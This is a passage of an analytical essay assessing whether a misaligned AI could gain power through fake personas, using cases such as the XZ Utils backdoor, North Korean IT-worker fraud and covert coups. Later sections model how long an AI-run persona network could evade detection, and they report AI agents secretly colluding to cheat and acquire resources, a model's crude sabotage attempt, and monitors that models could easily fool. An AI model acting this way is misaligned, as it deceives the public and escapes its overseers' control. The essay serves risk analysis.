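Some of the parties counted in the 75% would have won without secret help, so it did not decide all 12 elections. The coups are better evidence of a decisive effect, but they depended on officers who already commanded soldiers.

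False identities have played a supporting part in some coups. In 1954 the CIA ran a radio station that broadcast from outside Guatemala while posing as rebels in the Guatemalan jungle. The broadcasts exaggerated the strength of a few hundred armed exiles, and President Jacobo Árbenz resigned after his army refused to fight them. But the exiles and their aircraft were real, and Guatemalan officers feared that American troops would come next. A year earlier in Iran, agents posing as communists threatened Muslim clerics to turn them against the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Soldiers and paid crowds then removed him.

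Many of the successful campaigns turned out badly, and even a state with an army and a large budget often couldn't keep what it had gained. O'Rourke found that the target countries tended to become less democratic afterwards and more likely to suffer civil war and mass killing, although governments that attract coup plots are often unstable to begin with. Guatemala's new president was assassinated in 1957, and a 36-year civil war began there in 1960. The Shah kept power in Iran for 26 years, until a revolution replaced him with a government hostile to the United States.

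### What a record of no successes can tell us

Suppose researchers examine 100 exposed persona campaigns and find that none changed who held power. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each campaign had an independent chance *p* of success, the probability of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. The upper limit on the success rate, at the usual 95% confidence level, is therefore about 3%. For OpenAI's 30 campaigns alone, the limit would be about 9.5%. If one of the 100 were a success, as some people would say of Romania, the limit would rise to about 4.7%.

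These limits hold only if the campaigns are independent, but some share operators. For example, OpenAI found signs of a link between "Tech and Tariffs" and "Nine-emdash Line". Thirty related campaigns provide less information than thirty unrelated ones, so the real limits are somewhat higher.

A larger problem is that the calculation covers only exposed campaigns. Ten hidden successes alongside the 100 exposed failures would give a success rate of 10 in 110, or 9%. If there were also 400 hidden failures, the rate would be 10 in 510, or 2%. Counting hidden campaigns could therefore raise or lower the rate, depending on whether successes or failures are harder to find.

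Let *q* be the 3% limit for exposed campaigns, and let *r* be a failed campaign's chance of exposure divided by a successful one's. The limit for all campaigns, *p*, then follows from *p*/(1 − *p*) = *r* × *q*/(1 − *q*).

| Chance of exposure | Upper limit for all campaigns |
|---|---|
| Successes are twice as likely to come to light | 1.5% |
| Both are equally likely | 3% |
| Failures are twice as likely | 5.7% |
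| Failures are five times as likely | 13% |
| Failures are ten times as likely | 23% |

The last row means that a record of 100 exposed failures could no longer rule out a success rate as high as 23%, not that 23% of campaigns succeed.

The known cases may overstate or understate how often these campaigns succeed. A campaign that changes an election gives its victims a strong reason to investigate, as happened in Romania, while a few dozen accounts with no followers may disappear before anyone notices them. But careless operators are both easier to catch and less likely to succeed. OpenAI caught the people behind Dark Clark partly because they used ChatGPT to write up their work. A more careful team that wrote its own reports and approached three officials privately might have left nothing for OpenAI to find.

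### Campaigns that stayed secret for decades

A propaganda campaign run under a false identity can stay hidden for more than half a century. In 1965 Britain's Information Research Department, a secret propaganda unit in the Foreign Office, produced a newsletter presented as the work of patriotic Indonesians living abroad. British specialists in Singapore wrote it and sent it to influential Indonesians, including army officers, urging them to eliminate the country's Communist Party. Over the following months the army and its allies killed at least 500,000 people, and General Suharto pushed President Sukarno out of power. *The Observer* revealed the newsletter's role in 2021, using recently declassified files.

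The files can't show that the newsletter caused the change of government. The Indonesian army had its own reasons to destroy the Communists and didn't need foreign guidance on how to do it. The British may have strengthened a decision that the generals had already made. A researcher who counted only exposed campaigns in 1970 would have missed this case, and it is still unclear whether to count it as a success.

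Secret payments have also gone undiscovered for a long time. The CIA began paying conservative politicians in Japan before the 1958 election, and their party remained in government for decades. *The New York Times* reported the payments in 1994, and the State Department acknowledged them only in 2006. The CIA also funded the US National Student Association from the early 1950s until the magazine *Ramparts* exposed the funding in 1967. Most of the association's members did not know where the money came from, much like the staff of the false research centre in Latin America.

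The archives are also incomplete. They come disproportionately from democracies that eventually release their files, and even there many records are gone. In the early 1960s, the CIA destroyed most of its records of the 1953 coup in Iran. But governments hide their failures too. From 1949, Britain and the United States secretly sent exiles into Albania to start a revolt, and the Albanian authorities captured or killed most of them. O'Rourke relied heavily on declassified records and found 39 failures and 25 successes, so there is little reason to think a campaign worked just because it stayed secret.

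## How often have false identities won money or inside access?

Nobody knows what share of attempts succeed, because most failures leave no record, but the known gains are large. North Korea earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year by placing remote workers in foreign companies under false names. Americans reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025. Someone using an invented programmer's identity spent more than two years gaining control of software included in many Linux systems. Unlike campaigns aimed at voters, these schemes had to deceive only a few people at a time. Most produced income or access but very little power over what any institution did.

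### The programmer who didn't exist

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files. In 2021 it depended largely on one volunteer, Lasse Collin, who had maintained it since 2009. Several major versions of Linux loaded part of it into OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Anyone who could secretly alter XZ Utils might therefore get into those servers.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how a persona called Jia Tan gained that ability. Jia Tan sent a harmless improvement to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, then sent others. In April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of the changes. Another newcomer, Dennis Ens, joined the complaints in May. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems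 and that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. But *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) analysed the activity of the accounts around the project and found no direct link between them.

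By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code without anyone's approval. A few months later the persona was publishing new versions and had arranged to receive reports from Google's automated bug-finding service. Most of the persona's work over these years was on documentation and translations, which Przymus and Durieux think built credibility without attracting much scrutiny. In June 2023 a third unknown contributor, Hans Jansen, supplied a feature that the attack later needed, though it may have been a genuine improvement.

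In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the package that Linux distributors download, not in the public code that other programmers were likely to read. On an affected server, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands without logging in.

An unrelated software change nearly defeated the plan. On 29 February a programmer proposed removing the connection through which the backdoor reached OpenSSH, as part of routine work to simplify other software. The maintainers of that software accepted the change five days later, so future versions of Linux would have been safe from the attack. Jia Tan now had to get the backdoor into upcoming versions before the change reached them. Jansen reappeared on 25 March and asked Debian, a major Linux distributor, to adopt the latest version of XZ Utils, and other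 unknown accounts supported him.

Three days later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on database software, found the backdoor. He had noticed that logins were using too much processing power, one of the "few odd symptoms" he mentions in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Debian went back to an older version the same day, and GitHub suspended Jia Tan's account. The backdoor had reached only test versions of the major Linux systems, and there is no sign that anyone used it.

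The persona had spent 29 months on the project and had been able to change its code for about 15 of them, but it lost everything in a day. Mythos 5 attempted a much cruder version of this approach in AISI's July 2026 test, going straight to the malicious code without first earning anyone's trust.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea's government earns regular income from IT workers who pose as foreigners, get remote jobs and send most of their pay home. The fullest account is the MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The MSMT is a group of 11 countries that has monitored sanctions on North Korea since a Russian veto ended a UN panel's work in 2024.

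The group estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of these workers were abroad in early 2025, mostly in China, and that another 450 to 1,200 worked from North Korea. The UN panel's 2023 estimate was 3,000 to 10,000 abroad. According to the MSMT, the workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024 and may have kept as little as 5% to 10% of it.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At the reported average of $10,000 a month, 3,200 workers would earn $384 million a year, which is close to the bottom of the range. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts the 2024 total at nearly $800 million, which would require the same 3,200 people to earn more than $20,000 a month each. Some earn that much, but 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) gives the typical range as $3,500 to $10,000. Either there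 are more workers than the MSMT counted or the Treasury's total is too high.

One worker may run many personas. In late 2024, one used at least 12 to apply for jobs in Europe and the United States, mainly with defence companies and governments. The worker befriended recruiters, gave them fake references and had some personas vouch for others. After being dismissed, workers have also recommended their other personas to the same employer.

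The personas still depend on real people in the right country. An American company usually mails a new employee a laptop, so somebody in America has to receive it, keep it switched on and install software that lets the worker control it from abroad. A house full of these laptops is called a laptop farm. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a network that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies between 2021 and 2024, earning over $5 million. Six people in the United States hosted hundreds of computers and set up companies with no employees to receive the pay. Together they got nearly $700,000, or about 14% of the network's earnings.

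Other intermediaries earned less. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, Matthew Knoot of Nashville received $15,100 from a scheme that earned more than $250,000. He went to prison for 18 months. The department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes a man in Kyiv who sold stolen identities that North Koreans used to get into 40 American companies.

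Court documents explain more clearly how these schemes ended than how investigators first noticed them. Knoot's ended when the FBI searched his home in August 2023. In October 2024, agents searched eight locations connected with the larger network and found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that raids on more than 40 homes in Texas followed in September 2026. Even a fake worker needs a laptop at a physical address and an account to receive pay. Payment companies have closed some workers' accounts, which delayed or blocked their wages.

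The raids have not stopped the schemes. The FBI now finds North Koreans paying Americans to appear on camera, give fingerprints and take drug tests. The North Koreans also hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the job for a fraction of the salary. In those cases they contribute little except the false identity and the ability to get hired under it.

Some workers have used their access for more than earning a salary. Between January and April 2024, someone in the 80-identity scheme opened files containing export-controlled technical data at a Californian defence contractor. Since late 2024, dismissed workers have more often threatened to publish their former employers' data. IT workers may also have stolen $62.5 million from Munchables, an online game, in March 2024. The thieves struggled to move the money, and the game's operators recovered it after the developer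 responsible gave up the keys.

38 North criticises the MSMT for not settling whether these workers are meant mainly to earn money or also to attack their employers. The monthly quotas suggest that money usually comes first. A worker who steals data risks losing a salary that competent work might bring in for years.

### Fraud on an industrial scale

Online fraudsters have the most practice at maintaining a false identity with one person over time. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, they contact the victim through a text message, a dating app or an advertisement, then move the conversation to a private messaging service. They often introduce the victim to a group of supposed experts. The victim puts money into a fake trading site, sees fake profits and invests more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the fraudsters demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Criminal organisations in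 Southeast Asia run most of these operations and force trafficked people to write the messages.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the number of complaints and the reported losses for each type of crime. In business email compromise, criminals usually pose as an executive or a supplier to get an employee to send a payment.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
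|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |

Cryptocurrency schemes account for $7.2 billion of the reported losses. The real totals are higher, because many victims never report their losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites a Consumer Federation of America estimate that losses from all online crime were more than seven times the amount reported to the FBI.

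Even the lower figures show that strangers with invented biographies can persuade tens of thousands of people a year to part with large sums. In the persuasion experiments, paid volunteers could give away a small bonus at most. But the fraud victims expected a profit or a relationship in return, while an official who changes a rule for a persona is offered neither.

### Moving a market

Financial markets could offer a faster route because prices react to news within seconds, but the effect of a false report can be brief. On 23 April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 1%, and the broader S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. The news agency and the White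 House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

The hackers relied on the reputation of a real news agency rather than a persona they had built, and they lost that advantage as soon as the agency noticed. A new account could have posted the same words without moving prices. The lie was also easy to check, since reporters were in the White House at the time.

Making money from such a lie is harder than it looks. Someone who had bet $10 million on a fall and closed the bet at the bottom would have made about $100,000, and their broker would have had a record of a suspiciously well-timed trade. Earlier in 2013, a Scottish trader, James Craig, impersonated two well-known investment research firms on Twitter and accused two companies of fraud. One company's share price dropped by 28% before the exchange halted trading. American authorities, who charged Craig in 2015, said his own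 trades earned him about $100.

Truth Terminal, an AI persona on X, made far more money without hiding what it was. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand researcher and artist, created it in 2024 by training an open model partly on conversations between chatbots. It posted crude jokes and wrote about an invented internet religion. That July the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on the religion, and Truth Terminal promoted it. Within weeks the total supply of GOAT was worth more than $1 billion on paper, and people had sent a large amount of it to the AI's wallet.

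Ayrey controlled the wallet, so the AI could not spend the money without him. The buyers had no obligation to it either. They wanted the price to rise, and GOAT fell by more than 90% once they lost interest. Truth Terminal showed that an AI can attract money from people who know it is an AI, at least during a craze, but it gained no say in what they did afterwards.

### The cases compared

| Case | Target | Personas | Duration | Gain | How it came to light |
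|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | One volunteer, then Linux distributors | One main persona and at least three apparent helpers | 29 months | Control of the project's code; no known use of the backdoor | An engineer looked into slow logins |
| North Korean scheme with 80 identities | Recruiters at over 100 companies | At least 80 stolen identities | About three years | Over $5 million and some defence data | FBI investigation and searches |
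| Investment fraud in 2025 | Individuals with savings | Unknown | Often long, with no official average | $8.65 billion in reported losses | Victims couldn't withdraw their money |
| False AP tweet | Traders and trading software | None: a hijacked account | Minutes | No known profit | Immediate denials |
| Truth Terminal | Social media users and investors | One, openly an AI | Months | $50,000 and tokens worth millions on paper | Never hidden |

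Targeted deception has clearly achieved more than mass persuasion. No exposed online campaign has demonstrably put anyone into national office, whereas the first three cases in the table gave their operators at least part of what they apparently wanted. That doesn't mean a targeted attempt is more likely to succeed, because the public record leaves out most failed frauds. Researchers search for propaganda accounts and find even those that nobody reads, but fraud usually enters the statistics when a victim loses money and complains. People who ignore the first message seldom report it.

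Neither the FBI nor the MSMT reports how many approaches fail, but the number must be very large. If a fraudster spends $1 on each person approached and a successful fraud brings in $118,500, the fraudster breaks even with one success in 118,500 attempts. North Korean workers also pay freelancers to apply for as many jobs as possible.

Failures are almost as hard to count in open-source software. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, disclosed that people with little previous involvement had emailed it asking to become maintainers of one project. It refused, and announced the emails only because of the publicity about XZ Utils. There could also be undiscovered successes. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) reports that nobody had tried to search other projects automatically for behaviour like Jia Tan's. The one exposed case, XZ Utils, was discovered by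 luck, so there could be dozens of others or none.

Successful North Korean schemes are certainly missing from the court records. The operations involving Knoot and the 80 identities, another that led to a sentencing in May 2026, and one that prosecutors described in October together earned about $9 million over several years. That is less than 3% of the lowest estimate of what all the workers earned in 2024 alone. There have been other prosecutions, but most of the money evidently came from jobs that never led to a public case.

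### Income and power

False identities are much better for getting money than for gaining power over institutions, because the people who can supply money are interchangeable. A fraudster whose victim becomes suspicious can write to someone else, and a North Korean applicant rejected by one company can apply to another. The trading system in the electricity example needed a particular regulator to withdraw a specific rule, so it would have had no other regulator to approach if the staff had realized the retired engineer was fake.

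XZ Utils falls between the two. Collin was the only person who could hand over his project, but many other small projects are built into important software, and a patient attacker could have tried to take over several. Jia Tan also had real authority, since Linux distributors used what the persona published. That authority depended on other people's trust in a name, and they could withdraw that trust far faster than the persona had earned it.

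Money helps only if its owner can turn it into something useful. North Korea can spend its workers' pay on weapons because it already has a government, factories and an army, but it still depends on brokers in other countries to turn cryptocurrency into cash. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that one Russian broker is accused of laundering at least $3.5 million for a single North Korean company. An AI system with the same income would have no state behind it. It could hire the best energy lawyers to represent its invented consumers' group, but they would still have to persuade the regulator.

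Inside access may be more useful to a misaligned AI than money. A persona with a job at a cloud provider might be able to approve computing power for itself, and one with Jia Tan's backdoor could have entered servers belonging to thousands of organisations. The documented North Korean workers who misused their access mostly copied data or demanded money. None of the published cases describes a false employee who kept the job and secretly changed the company's decisions, although anyone who succeeded would have had good reason to leave no trace.

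## Would an AI do better than the human record suggests?

An AI system would probably do better than people at building a network of fake personas and running it day to day. It is much less clear that it would do better at turning the network into power. Most past campaigns that relied on fake accounts failed because few of the people who mattered paid attention, and rarely because they lacked writers. Adjusting the human record for an AI means working out which causes of failure an AI would remove and which new ones it would add.

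### What an AI would have in its favour

An AI could run each persona for very little money. Schroeder and colleagues use the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign to illustrate how cost, pace and the number of possible experiments limit human-run operations. They don't claim the campaign failed entirely for technical reasons, since its operators may also have wanted to spread doubt and distrust. But the agency's posts mostly reached a small group who already favoured Donald Trump, and cheaper posts would probably have reached the same people.

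An AI's low cost matters more if it lets the AI give many people personal attention. Conversation persuades better than a fixed message, and a human team can't hold long, well-informed conversations with thousands of people. The AI has no such advantage with a single target, because a human team can also study one person closely, as the people behind Jia Tan did with the maintainer of XZ Utils. The advantage is probably greatest with a few hundred or a few thousand people, such as a country's local councillors or the engineers in one industry, because a spy agency would struggle to befriend that many people individually.

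An AI could also be patient without being paid. Jia Tan's 29 months of work show that people can be patient too, but they need salaries and may want to change jobs. However, an AI would need to keep running for longer than most models stay in use.

Finally, copies of one model might share an aim and never defect, but the evidence is mixed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) repeats the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's description of groups of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated in summer 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The agents chose leaders, and some sacrificed themselves for others, which suggests strong loyalty. But they also debated and pressured one another, so they can't have agreed from the start.

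Copies may also be easier to question than human plotters. In the simulated workplaces described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro confessed to sabotage when its project lead asked pointed questions. A developer could ask a thousand copies the same questions separately, and a single honest answer might expose the plot.

### What would count against it

When personas are easy to create, everyone who uses them has a harder time getting attention. Schroeder and colleagues expect that as AI-written posts fill social media, users and ranking algorithms may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Some people may move to private groups or return to professional news outlets. These changes would shift value from new personas to old, trusted accounts. An AI might then gain more by winning over one well-known journalist than by inventing fifty commenters.

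Defenders will have AI too. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously scan for accounts whose behaviour is too well coordinated to be independent, and that users have optional "AI shields" to label or hide suspicious posts. They want to make networks of such accounts more expensive to run and easier to find, but don't expect to stop every one, and they warn that an AI could learn to imitate real grassroots campaigns. Platforms also have a reason to be lenient, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures their revenue depends on.

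A regulator's own AI assistant might do more to expose fake identities than any platform could. It could check in minutes whether someone claiming to be a retired engineer appears in old staff lists, which an official might never get around to doing. A fake biography that would have fooled a busy reader in 2016 may not pass a routine automated check. Other AI systems would also be trying to influence the same officials, including some working openly for companies that want the opposite decision.

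An AI also has more to lose from exposure than a government does. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some propagandists may welcome exposure, because it makes people doubt everything they read. Russian operators can lose a network and start another the next day from an office that no foreign police force can enter. A developer that discovers its model running a network can shut the model down and retrain it, unless a copy has escaped.

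Even a network that survives all this needs people to carry out decisions. The United States succeeded in 40% of its secret attempts to change foreign governments, and it relied on powerful local allies to do so. That rate is not much of a guide to an AI's chances unless the AI can recruit similar allies. Influencing a small administrative decision, however, might take only a few letters and a lawyer.

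### How human secrets leak

Large human plots can fail because somebody inside talks. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how quickly this should happen. He wanted to test beliefs such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. If *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, the probability *L* that it has leaked after *t* years is:

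*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ])

The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the *N* people leaks the secret in a year. For a small group, this probability is close to *p* × *N*, so doubling the number of people or the number of years roughly doubles the risk.

The formula assumes that everyone who knows the secret generally tries to keep it, that leaks happen independently, and that one leak, deliberate or accidental, ends the plot. It leaves out discovery by outsiders. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that a group which has kept its secret for ten years is no more or less likely to leak it next year than a new group of the same size.

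Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed scandals:

- the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, with up to 30,000 people over six years
- the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, with up to 6,700 people over 25 years
- the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests, with up to 500 people over six years

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of leaking by the time it did. This gave values of *p* from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. The table shows how many people could know a secret before the chance of a leak passed 5%. The middle column follows his own calculation, and the last column applies his formula to his highest estimate of *p*.

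| Years to keep the secret | Most people, lowest leak rate | Most people, highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,521 | 42 |
| 10 | 1,257 | 21 |
| 25 | 502 | 8 |
| 100 | 125 | 2 |

The gap between the columns shows how uncertain the estimates are. Grimes concedes that he probably counted far too many people, which makes *p* too low, since 30,000 was the agency's entire staff and most of them wouldn't have known about PRISM. He also used only secrets that came out, which could make *p* too high. He thinks the first error is larger, but nobody can check this against secrets that are still hidden. Tuskegee is an odd example of a secret, because its researchers published their results in medical journals for decades.

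The original mathematics also contained an error. For 5,000 conspirators who gradually died of old age, Grimes's graph showed the chance of exposure rising to 38% after 29 years and then falling. That is impossible, because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* by adding up the risk over time as the group shrinks. The results for groups of constant size didn't change.

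Under the formula, even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of lasting a year, because the expression in brackets can never exceed 1. This hardly affects the results for small groups, but it makes the formula unreliable for very large ones.

The Internet Research Agency is a rough test of Grimes's formula. It began work in 2013 and had an estimated 400 employees by 2015, when Lyudmila Savchuk took a job there to expose it. The formula gives a secret shared by 400 people between a 0.3% and a 17% chance of leaking within two years. One case can't refute a probability, but low-paid employees who write insults all day probably leak more often than career intelligence officers. Grimes expects *p*, the chance of a leak per person per year, to vary with how committed the participants are.

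### When no person knows the plan

In a self-directed campaign, *N* could be zero. Grimes counts only people who know about the deception, so the lawyer in the electricity example doesn't count, because she believes she works for a real consumers' group. His formula then gives a zero chance of exposure, however long the campaign lasts. He notes that a secret with no internal leaks could come out only through outside analysis, which his formula omits.

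A more useful version adds a second source of risk. Let *a* be the yearly rate of leaks by people who know the plan, and *b* the yearly rate at which outsiders uncover it from technical traces, such as payment records, server logs and similar wording. The chance that the network is still hidden after *t* years is:

exp(−(*a* + *b*) × *t*)

With no human conspirators, *a* is zero and only *b* matters. The lawyer can't leak a plan she has never heard of, but if she becomes suspicious, she can raise *b* by giving somebody a reason to look at the traces.

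For a small operation, removing the risk that a participant exposes it (*a*) changes very little. If five people were behind Jia Tan for 29 months, even Grimes's highest leak rate gives only about a 0.3% chance that one of them would have exposed the operation. It failed because an engineer investigated slow logins. Two other discoveries also did not depend on a defector. OpenAI caught Dark Clark partly through the operators' own use of ChatGPT, and unusual network traffic alerted AISI to the Mythos 5 incident.

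The benefit is much larger for an operation that needs a big staff. At Grimes's highest rate, a thousand people would have about a 35% chance of leaking a secret within two years. A thousand loyal copies of an AI would avoid that risk, but each would leave traces, some of which could be unusually revealing. Unlike human plotters, who can keep a plan in their heads, an AI may write its reasoning and its notes for later sessions on a computer that somebody else controls.

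### How long would a network stay hidden?

Nobody has measured the monthly chance of exposure, *c*, for an AI-run persona network, but a simple calculation shows how much it matters. If *c* is the same every month, the share of networks still hidden after *n* months is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of real risks.

| Monthly chance of exposure | Hidden after 1 year | Hidden after 2 years | Hidden after 5 years |
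|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 5% |
| 2% | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| 1% | 89% | 79% | 55% |

A modest difference in caution could separate the top row from the third. If each risky contact has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the network, about 20 contacts a month give a 2% monthly risk, and about 105 give a 10% risk. A few well-kept personas could therefore last for years, while a busy network run with the same skill would probably be exposed within a year. Being able to add personas easily is less of an advantage than it seems, because each one adds risky contacts.

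The risk of detection would change over time. Posts and payment records remain available for years, so a better detector released in 2028 could expose a persona through something it wrote in 2026. On the other hand, careless networks tend to get caught first, which lowers the average risk among those that remain. Suppose half of all networks have a 10% monthly risk of detection and half have a 2% risk. After two years, about 35% would still be hidden, and nearly nine in ten of those would be careful ones. If every network had the average risk of 6%, only 23% would survive.

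A network can also stay hidden for five years and still fail, for example because the official it writes to never changes her mind.

### Twenty copies are not twenty separate chances

An AI could run many campaigns at once. If each of 20 attempts has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A human operator can rarely make 20 serious attempts, so this is one of the better reasons to worry about an AI using a method with a poor record.

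However, attempts by copies of one model wouldn't be independent. The copies would have the same training, so they would tend to choose similar tactics and make the same mistakes. A tactic that seemed strange to one regulator would probably seem strange to the others.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model's general approach works at all. If it works, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and if it doesn't, every attempt fails. A single attempt still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 9%, half what it would be if the attempts were independent. The average number of successes stays the same despite this correlation, because if the approach works, more than one attempt will probably succeed.

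Exposure could also spread from one copy to the rest. Suppose 20 networks each have a 2% monthly risk of being exposed, and anyone who finds one can find the others. The chance that none is exposed in the first month is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The chance that all 20 stay hidden for two years is less than 1 in 10,000, compared with 62% for a single network with no links to others.

Such links are plausible for copies that run on a developer's servers. Once investigators know what one network looks like, the developer can search its records for similar activity and stop every copy. AISI ended all its test runs within an hour of discovering the Mythos 5 incident. Copies of an open model on machines in different countries would be harder to stop all at once, though similarities in their behavior might still help investigators find them.

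A developer that deletes a network of copies but leaves the model's goals unchanged may get another network, though the new one would have to start without the old one's accounts and friends. In Yudkowsky and colleagues' account, secret groups of OpenAI agents formed again after earlier groups had been wiped out.

### Would superior intelligence bring political power?

These calculations assume an AI with roughly human political skill. Some researchers think that a far more capable system would make the historical record irrelevant. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. It argues that AI won't stop at human ability, because computers usually become much better than people at a task soon after they can do it at all. Within a year, AI in the board game Go went from never having won a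 match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

They expect the same in every field, including economic and military ones. *AI 2027* applies this to politics and rates its fictional Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at it. On this view, the failures of Russian propagandists are as poor a guide to Agent-5's chances as a beginner's defeats at Go are to a champion's.

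Go is a doubtful comparison for politics. Its rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can play itself millions of times, with an immediate result each time. A politician gets few attempts at any important decision and may never learn why one failed. Other people can also change the rules, for instance by cancelling an election.

An AI might not need superhuman skill. A million copies that were each as good as an expert lobbyist, and that shared everything they learned, would be unlike any political organisation in history. But the copies would be competing with people who want power just as much and who notice when they start to lose. A campaign subtle enough to escape their notice may be too weak to beat them.

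Suppose hidden manipulation multiplied the odds of some outcome by ten, which would be a huge effect. A candidate with a 30% chance of winning would then have an 81% chance, but one with a 1 in 1,000 chance would have only about a 1 in 100 chance. Even very good manipulation would work best on decisions that were already close. An AI with time to choose could look for close decisions, but the decision it most needed to influence, such as whether to shut it down, might not be close.

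Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that greater intelligence necessarily brings greater power. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. The central disagreement, according to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, is that people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system is a more powerful one, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine whether capability becomes power.

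*AI as Normal Technology* bases its case partly on how slowly new technology spreads. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built with it, their first users and the wider changes that follow. He sees a "big gap between models and products". This is a good reason to expect that governments will be slow to let AI make decisions, but it offers less protection against hidden personas, which can write to offices that use no AI.

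Their argument about institutions applies much more directly to personas. A minister who believes everything a false expert tells her may still need a vote in parliament, money from the treasury and approval from a court. Each step brings in people who haven't met the expert and may want something else. This fits the historical record well for changes of government, but less well for XZ Utils, where one tired volunteer could hand over control without asking anyone.

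The two sides are also partly talking about different systems. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, Narayanan and Kapoor say their account of how people and AI will divide up work doesn't apply to "superintelligent" AI, an idea they consider incoherent as usually described. Someone could therefore accept their account of the next ten years and still fear a later system. Competition could also weaken the institutions their account relies on, if companies and governments remove human checks for fear of falling behind.

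### METR's judgement about current systems

METR's October 2026 review doesn't take either side in this dispute because it concerns current AI, whose low risk it attributed mainly to limited capabilities. In it, Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

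This was a fairly quick review of one document, and neither the document nor the review assessed persona networks separately. But their reason for calling the risk low should also apply to such networks, which depend on going unnoticed. One of Anthropic's main claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations listed in its report include the possibilities that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

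METR had found signs of the same limits in the spring. According to 80,000 Hours, models at all four AI companies METR studied could start small unauthorised runs. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic found several weaknesses that a model could exploit, including unmonitored cloud jobs and monitoring systems that were trivial to fool. But the models were "comically bad" at important parts of the process, so they couldn't do meaningful damage at the time.

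The safety that comes from weak capabilities may not last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If AI does speed up research, weak capabilities will keep people safe for less time.

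### What each view predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions. The other predictions in the table are inferences from each position.

| Position | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
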